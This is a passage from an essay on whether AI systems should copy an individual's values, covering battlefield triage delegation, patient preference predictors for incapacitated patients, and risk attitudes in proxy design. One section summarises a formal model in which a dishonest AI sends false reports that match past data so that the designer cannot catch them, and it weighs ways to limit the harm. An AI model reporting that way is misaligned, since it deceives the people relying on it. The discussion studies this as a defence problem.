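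The design probably made the correlation larger than it would be in practice, because the researchers picked the most and least aligned targets for each person, and real candidates for a job would seldom differ so much. But people's ratings are noisy, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is.

McVay and colleagues also made participants choose between the aligned system and the baseline. They chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the second phase's target, up from 60%, so the programme has reached its goal on this measure. The odds of choosing the aligned system rose by a factor of 2.75 for each unit of alignment. For someone with even odds, one more unit would raise the chance of choosing it from 50% to 73%.

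Alignment explains 5% of the variation in trust but determines 85% of choices. This is possible because a small preference that nearly everyone shares can produce very one-sided choices. Suppose two medics rate a baseline system and an aligned system out of ten. The wary medic gives them 2 and 3, and the trusting medic gives them 7 and 8. Both would choose the aligned system every time, but the correlation between alignment and trust across the four ratings is only 0.20, because most of the variation is between the medics.

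When forced to choose, the wary medic picks the aligned system but hardly trusts it, and would probably keep the decision if allowed to. McVay and colleagues' 85% is evidence that people prefer a delegate with their own priorities to one without, but it gives little evidence of how many want a delegate at all. To measure that, researchers would need to let participants decide for themselves or hand the case to a colleague. They could also replace the baseline with a system that follows a published triage protocol, which would be harder to beat than a language model with no target.

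A single score may also hide which differences people mind. A medic might hand decisions to a colleague who takes more personal risks, but refuse one who treats their own unit's wounded first. McVay and colleagues report one correlation for all the single-attribute tests together, so their result can't show whether people make this distinction. Before the rescoring, Cohn and colleagues found an effect for lives saved but none for quality of life, which gives some reason to test each attribute separately.

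### Would people delegate to a machine at all?

Other research is mixed. The 32 physicians in the rapid triage study rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine, law, driving and the military. But they also cite Candrian and Scherer (2022), who found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, because a machine without motives of its own seemed less likely to betray them. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized*, participants described autonomous systems as unbiased more often than they did health staff.

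*Who is more trustworthy*, a 2026 study of medical triage, found that people trusted a human triage doctor more than an AI one, although the AI lost less trust when it seemed more human. This matters for In the Moment because participants in Cohn and colleagues' studies didn't know whether they were judging a human or an AI. Telling them it was an AI would probably have lowered their ratings. If ratings fell equally for aligned and misaligned systems, the effect of alignment would remain, but some people might also care less about a machine's priorities than about a colleague's.

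The British trial has the same limitation. Dstl ran it in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. It covered merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life that patients stood to gain. Researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them, and participants decided whether they trusted that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl described the trial in March 2026 without giving results or the number of participants, so it doesn't yet show whether the American findings hold elsewhere.

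Virtual reality can also be used to test the profiles themselves, since someone who answers written questions calmly might act differently with casualties in view and a threat nearby. McVay and colleagues report that participants' profiles predicted how they behaved in a freer, more immersive simulation, including the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they tagged people for priority. Their presentation doesn't give the sizes of these effects. If they are substantial, a profile captures more than a habit of answering questionnaires, although participants in a simulation still know that nobody will die.

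### When people trust a system that shares their errors

Cohn and colleagues treat the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness as well as something that raises trust. But people can trust a system that makes bad decisions. A medic with poor judgement may well trust a system that copies that judgement, and the system would then score as highly trustworthy.

In a pilot study, Smith and colleagues gave simulated triage scenarios to 263 civilians, who each judged AI decisions that either matched or contradicted their own. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. If half the participants would give a disagreeing AI at least a certain rating, about 65% would give an agreeing AI at least that rating. Because the participants had no medical training, the AI's agreement with them was poor evidence that it understood triage.

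Experience doesn't necessarily protect people from confirmation bias. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgements.

Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's explanation automatically, had to press a button to see it, or got none. Trust was lower without explanations, but not significantly (p = 0.10). Explanations had the greatest effect when the participant already agreed with the AI. This is worrying because a good explanation is most useful when the AI's decision accounts for something the person has missed.

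A simple example shows what trusting by similarity can cost. Imagine 100 cases in which a medic has to judge which of two casualties will die sooner without treatment. The medic is right in 80. One system copies the medic exactly, so it agrees in all 100 cases and is also right in 80. Another system is right in 90, and its errors are unrelated to the medic's:

| | Medic right | Medic wrong |
|---|---|---|
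| Second system right | 72 cases | 18 cases |
| Second system wrong | 8 cases | 2 cases |

The medic and the second system agree in only 74 cases. When they disagree, the system is right more than twice as often as the medic. A medic who chooses whichever system agrees with them more often will still choose the copy, even though it makes twice as many mistakes as the second system and corrects none of the medic's.

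In the Moment's researchers could fairly reply that their programme is about decisions with no right answer, unlike this example. If two medics understand the injuries perfectly and one cares more about saving the most lives, neither is making an error. A medic who wants a stand-in then has good reason to want one with the same priorities, just as people choose a friend who knows their wishes to act for them.

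This reply works for pure differences in values, but real triage decisions also depend on beliefs about the facts. A medic who treats the least injured first may want to save as many people as possible, or may simply be too pessimistic about the others' chances of survival. Cohn and colleagues reduced this problem by giving participants injury scores, but on a battlefield, a system modelled on the medic's choices could copy the pessimism as if it were a value. Some sincerely held values may also be wrong for the job. If a medic gives too much priority to their own unit, a system that does the same will seem more reliable to that medic than to everyone else.

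Medics also have little evidence of how similar a system is to them. Each scenario in Cohn and colleagues' later study showed six decisions, so a medic could easily mistake an imperfect match for a perfect one. A system that disagrees with the medic in one case out of ten has a 53% chance of agreeing on all six (0.9⁶ = 0.53), and one that disagrees in one case out of five has a 26% chance.

### Delegating when alignment is unknown

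Someone who can't tell whether a system shares their aims still has to decide how much to rely on it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this problem mathematically, using the example of a risky treatment. A designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating a patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment. The designer chooses which extra facts about patients an AI may use, and the AI reports how those facts relate to need. The designer then treats any group in which at least half the patients need treatment, according to the report.

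In the opening example, 40% of patients need the treatment, and an extra fact divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this truthfully. The designer then treats everyone in that group and gains 0.4 per patient on average.

At worst, the AI falsely reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the past data and the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0. If those are the only two options, consulting the AI makes sense only for a designer who gives the good outcome more than 60% of the weight.

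Limiting how many patients the AI can affect gives the designer some protection. If 25% of patients need treatment, the designer can let the AI use only a fact that is true of 1% of all patients. A dishonest AI can get that 1% treated wrongly. It can't get the other 99% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, and the designer knows that only a quarter of all patients do. The limit also reduces the benefit of an honest AI, which can help at most 1% of patients.

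This protection is weaker when patients are evenly split between those who need treatment and those who don't. If half of all patients need it, a dishonest AI can get either the 1% or the 99% treated. Even so, Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer who becomes more worried should stop using the AI first for groups in which past data point clearly one way, and last for groups near an even split. Past data give little guidance in evenly split groups, so an honest AI has the most to add there.

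The dishonest AI in this model is deliberately hostile, which a triage system is unlikely to be. But the worst case limits the harm from any false report that fits the data, including an honest mistake. A bigger difference from triage is that the model relies on records of who needed treatment, and no record can show whether a medic was right to put an innocent casualty before one who caused the explosion.

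Checking totals is still a weak test in triage, because a system can match a medic's average tendency and yet disagree with the medic about every casualty. A medic who is unsure of a system could follow Fudenberg and Liang's approach by handing over only a few decisions at first, such as the order in which to see people with minor wounds.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should weigh how closely a system shares their values against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions are open to it. Trusting a system with whatever problem comes up requires nearly perfect agreement in values and complete trust in its beliefs, conditions that are rarely met. For a narrower job, a system whose priorities differ slightly from a medic's could be the better delegate if it is much better at spotting internal bleeding. The alignment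 score used by In the Moment would rank that system below one that shares the medic's priorities but misses the bleeding.

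## Decisions about the modelled person's own life

A patient in a coma can't decide whether to hand a treatment decision to a machine, as a medic can with a triage decision. Somebody else has to choose the treatment, whether or not the patient would have trusted them to. These patients have the strongest claim of any modelled person to have their values followed, because people with capacity (the ability to understand and make a decision) may generally accept or refuse treatment for themselves.

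Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, estimate that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key decisions are due. Many have left no advance directive (a document stating what treatment they would want), and the directives that exist are often too vague to settle the decision.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

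### Two standards for deciding

A surrogate is someone, usually a relative, who decides for a patient. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose what would benefit the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances.

Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. Wishes that the patient stated in advance come first. If there are none, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, based on the patient's values, past choices and remarks. The best-interests standard comes last, for patients who never had capacity or whose values nobody knows. Substituted judgement and best interests can conflict. A reasonable person might accept a life-saving blood transfusion, but a surrogate for a committed Jehovah's Witness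 should refuse it under substituted judgement.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances with capacity intact, and the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Anyone who accepts the claim only has to answer the question correctly, so fidelity of choice becomes the central aim. In the kidney case, by contrast, even a perfect prediction of the physician's choice would not settle whether anyone should follow it.

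Some people reject all or part of the claim because they think the family's well-being should count too, even against the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that such conflicts may be rare, because most patients care about their families' well-being and would take it into account themselves.

### How well relatives guess

Researchers test surrogates by giving patients hypothetical scenarios and separately asking relatives to predict the patients' answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with recovery unlikely after several months. Both patient and relative are asked whether the patient would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped.

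Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report a review of 16 such studies. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin appointed by default, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that physicians did worse than relatives.

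Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. Their average accuracy of 68% is well above the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but guessing can also reach 68% when most patients want the same thing. Suppose 80% of patients would refuse a certain treatment. A stranger who knew only this figure and guessed "refuse" for a random 80% of patients would be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and one who always guessed "refuse" would be right 80% of the time. The average therefore doesn't show how much relatives know about the particular patient.

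The studies also couldn't measure what patients want once they have lost capacity, so every answer came from someone imagining a future illness. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real surrogates predict patients' wishes correctly less than 68% of the time, because they also have to make sense of medical facts while frightened and grieving. Patients' answers may change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

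This task can harm surrogates' mental health. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a third of those deciding for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82% among those who made end-of-life decisions.

### Predicting from people like the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as accurately as their relatives do. Most Americans in the surveys they found regarded permanently losing the ability to reason, remember and communicate as no better than death. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. But many people wanted treatment if it had even a 1% chance of returning them to a state they found acceptable.

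The resulting rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and doesn't want it otherwise. Shalowitz and colleagues applied the rule to the scenarios from earlier studies that had enough information. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Both scored well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

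A rule that uses no information about the patient therefore predicted the patient's wishes as accurately as people who had often known the patient for decades. But if 75% of people would refuse treatment in a hopeless coma, the rule is wrong about the other 25%, including someone whose religion has always required them to accept it. A predictor can only do better by using facts about people that are associated with unusual preferences.

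Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, a large survey would record people's treatment preferences in many hypothetical situations, along with their age, sex, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient would most likely want, given the patient's own characteristics. Rid and Wendler suggested the predictor could inform the discussion between doctors and family, set a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or set a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override.

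A default needs a cut-off for how likely refusal must be before treatment is withheld, and the most likely answer isn't always the right one to act on. Suppose a patient thinks dying when they wanted treatment is five times as bad as being kept alive when they didn't. Withholding treatment is then the better choice only if the chance that they would refuse it is above 5/6, or 83%, so the 75% figure from the coma survey wouldn't be enough. For a patient who thinks unwanted treatment is five times as bad as an unwanted death, the cut-off falls to 1/6, or 17%. A hospital that sets one cut-off for everyone is deciding how bad each error is, and that depends on the patient's values.

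### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues propose a *personalised* predictor, which they call the P4. Developers would take a general language model and train it further on text by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. They would also include any questionnaire answers or choices the patient had made between hypothetical treatments. They could repeat medical material more often in training so that it counted for more than, say, a shopping history. Whether the patient has agreed to this use of private messages is a separate problem.

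Doctors and family could then query what Earp and colleagues call a "digital psychological twin". It would estimate which treatment the patient wanted, how strongly, and how the patient wanted others to decide. The strength of that preference matters for the cut-off above. In S's case, a population model might show that most women of her age and background would refuse tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writing might indicate that she would accept it.

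As of April 2026, this was still a proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write that they were still working on a prototype. They point to progress elsewhere, including a study in which language models given interviews with people predicted those people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. But Marchegiani (2026) points out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the models in that study had the interview in their prompt when they answered. Years of messages may not fit in a prompt, and training a model further on them is a different technique that might well do worse.

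### The first tests

The most direct test so far used survey data instead of private writing. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences.

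All three models did better than the participants' partners, even the one that used only demographic facts. According to the podcast Code & Cure, only about 800 participants had partners in the study, so this comparison covers less than half of the sample. The result makes it plausible that statistics can add to what a family knows, but the best model's accuracy was 70.6%, barely above the 68% in the earlier review, and it would still be wrong about nearly three people in ten. Resuscitation is also a simple yes-or-no question. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that predictors have neglected the setting, the timing and the people involved, all of which matter when doctors must decide quickly after a severe brain injury.

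An overall score can also hide poor accuracy for a minority. A predictor could reach 70.6% by being right about 73% of a majority group and only 49% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients. Howard and colleagues raise the subtler problem that some preferences come from injustice. They cite evidence that African Americans tend to want more aggressive care at the end of life partly because they don't trust staff to do everything for them. A predictor could be accurate about this preference and still help perpetuate the distrust behind it.

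Choosing what to predict is difficult too. In a post on a BMJ blog, a team planning a resuscitation predictor asked whether to train it on the instructions in patients' records or on what patients would have wanted. Records are easier to get, but an instruction that a doctor wrote after a hurried talk with the family may reveal little about the patient's wishes.

Language models have had mixed results in predicting treatment choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 some of a patient's answers and had it predict others. It was right 53% of the time with five sample answers and 64% with ten, and more than ten barely helped. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people in Singapore train a prototype to represent them in planning their future care, and report 86.7% agreement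 with it. This result is encouraging, but the sample was small, and people may accept a reasonable suggestion they wouldn't have made themselves.

In October 2025, Ars Technica reported on work towards AI surrogates by Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington, who also wrote *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). University of Washington Bothell's *creating digital familial bonds after life* (2025) recounts how Ahmad had set out a decade earlier to build a chatbot that imitates his late father, because his children would never know their grandfather. Sounding like his father is enough for that chatbot, but an AI surrogate has to be right about what a patient would choose, and a convincing voice is no evidence that it is.

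### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Critics of the population-based predictor start from the justification for using it, which is that substituted judgement respects the autonomy the patient used to have. They argue that respecting someone's autonomy means deciding for reasons that person had or would have accepted. S would hardly have said "refuse the feeding, because most women of my age and education would". So a decision based on such statistics fails to respect her, even if she would have made the same one.

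One reply rejects the requirement about reasons. Howard and colleagues cite studies in which most patients preferred methods that predicted their wishes more accurately over methods that spared their families stress. Someone who says "use whatever is most likely to get it right" has given their own reason for using statistics. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in an advance directive whether they would want a predictor or a relative to decide. The objection is much weaker for patients who did so, but it remains for those who never considered the matter.

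The personalised predictor is the other reply, since it draws on the patient's own statements and choices. According to Marchegiani, the bioethicist Annoni thinks this isn't enough, because respecting autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through some act of self-determination. People say things in messages that they wouldn't want a hospital to act on. If S once wrote to a friend that she would rather die than be fed through a tube, she was making a remark, not the decision she would have made by signing a directive that said so.

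Funer and Hempeler make a similar point, using Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's argument that a directive is a choice the patient has made, as well as good evidence of what they would choose. Even a perfect prediction of a patient's preference isn't a choice the patient made. This is a good reason to put directives first, which Earp and colleagues accept, but it doesn't help S's family, who have no directive. They can rely on the predictor, on their own guesses (which are also predictions) or on her best interests.

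Earp and colleagues also mention proposals to let the predictor draft an advance directive while the person still has capacity, so that they can correct and approve it. The directive would then be the person's own choice, as long as they read it properly.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani objects that the personalised predictor is useless even for its intended purpose. If the patient's records contain evidence of what the patient would want, the family and doctors can read it directly, so the predictor is unnecessary. If the records contain no such evidence, the language model fills the gap with patterns from its general training. Its answer is then no more personal than the population-based predictor's, and it misleads anyone who thinks it came from the patient.

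She imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. A month earlier, Alice wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. The predictor might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message is better evidence because it shows when she wrote it, to whom, and how serious she was. The predictor would give an equally confident answer even if Alice had never discussed anything relevant.

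In a more realistic case, the evidence conflicts. Suppose Alice's church taught that withdrawing life support was a sin, and she repeated this to her family for years. Recently, she told a friend privately that she had begun to doubt it. Training on all her messages would favour the view she stated most often. Giving recent messages more weight wouldn't fix this, because she was still telling her family the old view.

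Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant passages in the patient's records and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them. She accepts that this exposes more private material than a prediction does, such as an affair or a loss of faith the patient had kept from the family.

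The dilemma is strongest where the evidence is either decisive or missing, but evidence can also consist of many weak clues. Suppose Alice left five remarks, each one and a half times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. No single remark would persuade anybody, but if they are independent, together they turn even odds into 7.6 to 1, an 88% probability that she would refuse. Relatives reading the remarks might easily miss this. A good statistical model would combine the clues correctly, although nobody has shown that a language model trained on someone's emails would do so. This reply therefore supports personalised prediction in general more than it supports the P4.

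The retriever also leaves the judgement to surrogates, whose inaccuracy prompted the search for predictors. If conversations with the patient haven't made surrogates more accurate, reading old messages might not either, although a dated message is harder to misremember than a conversation. An experiment could test this by asking relatives to predict a competent person's choices with the retrieved passages, with a predictor's answer, with both or with neither.

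Using both would also reduce the danger of misleading people. If the search finds nothing relevant, the doctors can tell the family that the prediction is a guess based on other people. Marchegiani is right that doctors can't reliably learn this from the predictor alone, because current methods can't trace its answer back to particular messages.

### Checking a prediction that nobody can confirm

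The critics conclude that no one can show the predictor to be accurate for the kind of patients it will be used on, though this seems a reasonable thing to demand of a tool for life-and-death decisions. Those patients can't confirm a prediction. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody will ever know whether the prediction was right. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want, so their answer may differ from the one they would have given before.

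Earp and colleagues accept these facts but not the conclusion, because the same problem affects every way of guessing what a patient would want, including relying on relatives or doctors. They recommend comparing the methods on people who can still answer, as Starke and colleagues did. Researchers could also question patients shortly before they are likely to lose capacity, and again if they recover.

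This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject predictors but trust relatives. But the comparison may be biased towards the machine, because a model that learns from survey answers is scored on the same sort of answers. A husband asked to predict his wife's reply may instead predict what she would want in intensive care, and a survey would count him wrong even if he were right about that. Healthy people can also misjudge how they would feel about living with a disability, and a model trained on their answers would reproduce the mistake. Questioning patients before and after a period of incapacity would help show how large these problems are.

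### What surrogates want

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people from four American hospitals who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one said they would support using a population-based predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, ten of them strongly. Some saw it as a starting point or a second opinion, and one woman, who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, thought it might make people feel less alone.

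The support was conditional, since 24 of the 26 interviewees thought the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor. One said that whatever the tool recommended, "it's still the loved one's decision". In the abstract, Howard and colleagues say that all five interviewees who didn't support the predictor based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but the results give this reason for only two. The interviewees were a convenience sample, mostly women and all from cities, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

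Surrogates argued that they should have the authority because they carry the responsibility, but most patients in earlier studies wanted the decision to follow their own preferences. The patients have the better argument under substituted judgement, because a surrogate's authority comes from speaking for the patient and weakens if the surrogate ignores good evidence of the patient's wishes. Five interviewees saw no need for a predictor because they thought they already knew what the patient wanted, but even people who have known a patient for decades are often wrong about this.

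A weak default would be a sensible compromise. The doctors would suggest the predicted treatment, and a surrogate with information the model lacked could object. This would work less well for S, whose husband and parents would each have reason to accept the prediction only if it matched their own view. They would need to agree on how much weight to give the prediction before they saw it.

### When the modelled person bears the result

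Errors in a model of the physician's values harm kidney patients, whereas errors in a model of S's values harm S herself. No one else's claim to an organ competes with S's wishes, so a more faithful model directly benefits the person affected by the decision.

This also changes what to do when the model can't tell which option the person would choose. A coin flip can be a fair way to choose between two kidney patients, but not to decide whether S lives. It would be better to continue her treatment for a while and look for more evidence, because treatment can still be stopped later but a death can't be undone. The exception is if she would have found the waiting itself intolerable.

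Predicting what a patient would want is separate from allocation only while the hospital has no other use for the prediction. Five of the surrogates worried that a predictor might be used to deny patients expensive care. If intensive care is full, acting on a prediction that one patient would refuse treatment also frees a bed for another. The prediction can be good evidence of what the first patient wants, but it is no reason to give the second patient the bed if the first wants to stay.

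## Decisions about other people: the individual's values or the institution's

S's values should settle whether her tube feeding continues, because it is her life. A physician choosing between two kidney patients can't claim authority on that ground, because their own life isn't at stake, so any authority they have comes from their job. Hospitals leave some decisions to physicians because physicians know about patients and their illnesses. That knowledge is a good reason to follow a physician's view of how long a transplant will last, but a much weaker reason to follow their view that the young should come before the old, because medical training doesn't give them special expertise on that question.

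### Whose proxy is the system?

Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the uncertainty about whom a machine acts for. Her low-level agents are the people who would have faced a single decision if the machine hadn't been there. Her high-level agents can set the behaviour of many machines at once. In the kidney case, the physician on duty is the low-level agent. The high-level agents include the company that designs the software, a network that installs it in a hundred hospitals, and the regulator that approves it.

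The answer affects how a designer frames the decision. If the system is a proxy for the physician, the designer asks what the physician should do about these two patients tonight. If it is a proxy for the network, the designer asks what will happen to all the patients when a hundred copies follow the same rule for years. Thoma argues that the two framings can lead to different designs when outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are in medicine, despite the principle that whatever is right in one case is right in every similar case.

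### One rescue and a hundred rescues

In her main example, a machine must send its only rescue team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Everything else is equal.

Responding to the second accident saves 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 lives on average, so a risk-neutral machine, which considers only the average, will always choose it. Thoma believes that many people would choose the first accident even after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She also considers a version in which the chance of saving three is only 34%. The average is then 1.02 lives, so the machine would still choose the second accident over saving one person for certain.

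This kind of caution differs from ordinary caution about money. Someone who takes £100 for certain instead of an even chance of £300 may do so because the second and third hundred pounds would benefit them less than the first. If every life counts equally, each further life matters as much as the first, so a person who chooses the first accident is averse to risk itself.

Now suppose that one agent has to settle many such choices at once and must give the same answer to all of them:

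| Number of choices | Saved by always choosing the certain rescue | Average saved by always gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Over 100 choices, gambling saves fewer than 100 people only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. Thoma puts the chance at less than 0.5%, which is correct but understates her case. An agent who insisted on the certain rescue every time would save about 50 fewer people on average to avoid that tiny risk.

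The advantage grows much more slowly when the gamble is only slightly better. In the 34% version, gambling has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people after 100 choices, and that chance falls below 1% only after roughly 27,000. Rare harms also take many repetitions to average out. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, but over 100 there would probably be no deaths either way.

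A faithful model of a person would copy their caution, so a model of a cautious rescue coordinator would choose the certain rescue. If a hundred rescue centres installed such models, they would almost certainly save fewer people in total than if they had installed a less faithful, risk-neutral system, even though no coordinator would disagree with any of their own model's choices.

Thoma concludes that proxies for low-level agents must allow for caution, perhaps through a setting that each user chooses. Where the designer doesn't know the users' attitudes to risk, she suggests using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Proxies for high-level agents should be risk neutral. Designers usually train artificial agents to achieve as much of a given goal as possible on average, and so have in effect already sided with the high-level agents, perhaps without realising it.

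### What the argument depends on

Repeating the gamble protects against bad luck only if the outcomes are independent. Suppose all the riskier accidents happen in the same flood, and the water blocks either every road or none. Gambling a hundred times would then save either 300 people or nobody, with an even chance of each, even though the average is still 150.

A less obvious problem is that copies of one system will tend to make the same mistake, whereas human coordinators might misjudge the odds in different directions. If the software estimates a 50% chance of success everywhere and the true figure is 30%, gambling saves only 90 people on average over 100 choices, and it does worse than the certain rescue about 78% of the time. High-level agents therefore need good evidence about the probabilities before relying on the averages.

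The choice also has to recur often enough. A national transplant network makes thousands of decisions a year, whereas an army might face a given kind of dilemma three times in a campaign. The gamble would still be better on average for the army, but it could easily turn out worse, so a commander who preferred the certain rescue wouldn't be rejecting an option that was almost sure to do better.

Finally, someone must be responsible for the total. Before machines made such decisions, usually nobody was, because a human coordinator would rarely face even one choice as dramatic as this. The designer of a hundred systems determines the total, and Thoma thinks it would be artificial to make the designer ignore it. But if each hospital chose its own level of caution, the designer could fairly reply that the total came from a hundred decisions that were the hospitals' to make. A transplant network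 couldn't fairly say the same, because its job is to look after all the patients on the list.

Totals also leave out how the risks are shared. Suppose there is one victim at the first accident and three at the second. If the machine gambles, the person at the first accident has no chance of rescue, and anyone who thinks each victim is owed a chance will object however many times the choice recurs. Thoma mentions, but sets aside, the related worry that if one of two people must come to harm, looking only at averages gives no reason to toss a coin instead of just picking one.

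The victims' point of view can also support the gamble. Someone who knew they would be one of the four victims, but not which one, would have a 1/4 chance of surviving if the team took the certain rescue and a 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 chance if it gambled. This reasoning applies to a single accident, so the affected people may have grounds to reject a coordinator's caution even in the case where Thoma finds it reasonable. In allocation, the affected people are usually neither low-level nor high-level agents, so a designer who considers only those two perspectives could easily overlook them.

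### Reasons to follow the individual

Thoma finds one argument for the low-level view promising. People reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, as they do about whether age should count. A government or company that builds one answer into every machine imposes it on everyone who disagrees. It could stay neutral by leaving each decision to an individual, for example through personal settings.

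Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, reaches a similar conclusion from medical ethics. His main example is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks a patient's heart back into rhythm. A patient near the end of life may no longer want these shocks, and Millar argues that the design should let patients control the setting themselves unless there is a good reason against it. He regards the device as a moral proxy for whoever chose its setting. If an engineer or doctor chose it, the device may act against the patient's wishes, which Millar calls paternalism by design.

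Millar extends the argument to a man called Steve, whose self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into a wall and kill Steve. If the manufacturer's engineers have decided in advance what the car will do, it acts on the manufacturer's behalf. Millar considers this paternalistic even if Steve would have chosen the same, because Steve had no part in the decision. He wants designers to tell users about such choices and let users make them.

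Millar argues that Steve should make the decision because Steve's life is at risk and the manufacturer's is not. This is a strong reason for the defibrillator, where no other patient's life depends on the setting. In the tunnel, however, the child's life is at risk too, and the child has no say in how the car is set. In the kidney case, the physician's life isn't at risk, so Millar's reason would give the decision to the two patients, who can't both have the kidney.

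Professional discretion seems to give physicians a better claim. Thoma points out in an essay on the same problem that laws and rules only partly control what medical professionals do, and leave the remaining decisions to individuals. This discretion is useful because a physician can notice things that no rule anticipated. For example, a physician might learn that a patient missed dialysis because the local clinic closed, not through carelessness. Such a fact can't affect a model's output unless somebody has recorded it and the designer has included it as a feature. This defence of discretion therefore supports leaving decisions with the physician, but not giving them to a model that copies the physician's weights.

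A better argument for individual models is that they preserve some influence for minority views. Suppose 60% of physicians would give a kidney to the 30-year-old and 40% to the 70-year-old. If each physician's model decides an equal share of such cases, patients like the 70-year-old get about 40% of those kidneys. If a network instead applies the majority's view everywhere, these patients get none. A network that adopts a mistaken view also repeats the mistake in every hospital. Thoma warns that high-level control would give governments and technology companies power over decisions that neither used to make.

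People close to the outcome may also feel responsible for it. A physician who must tell a family that their father won't get the kidney will find this harder if the system chose on grounds the physician rejects. This burden gives the hospital a reason to consult its physicians. However, the hospital could also reduce the burden by making clear that the policy is its own, and the patients have much more at stake than the physician does.

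### Reasons for a common setting

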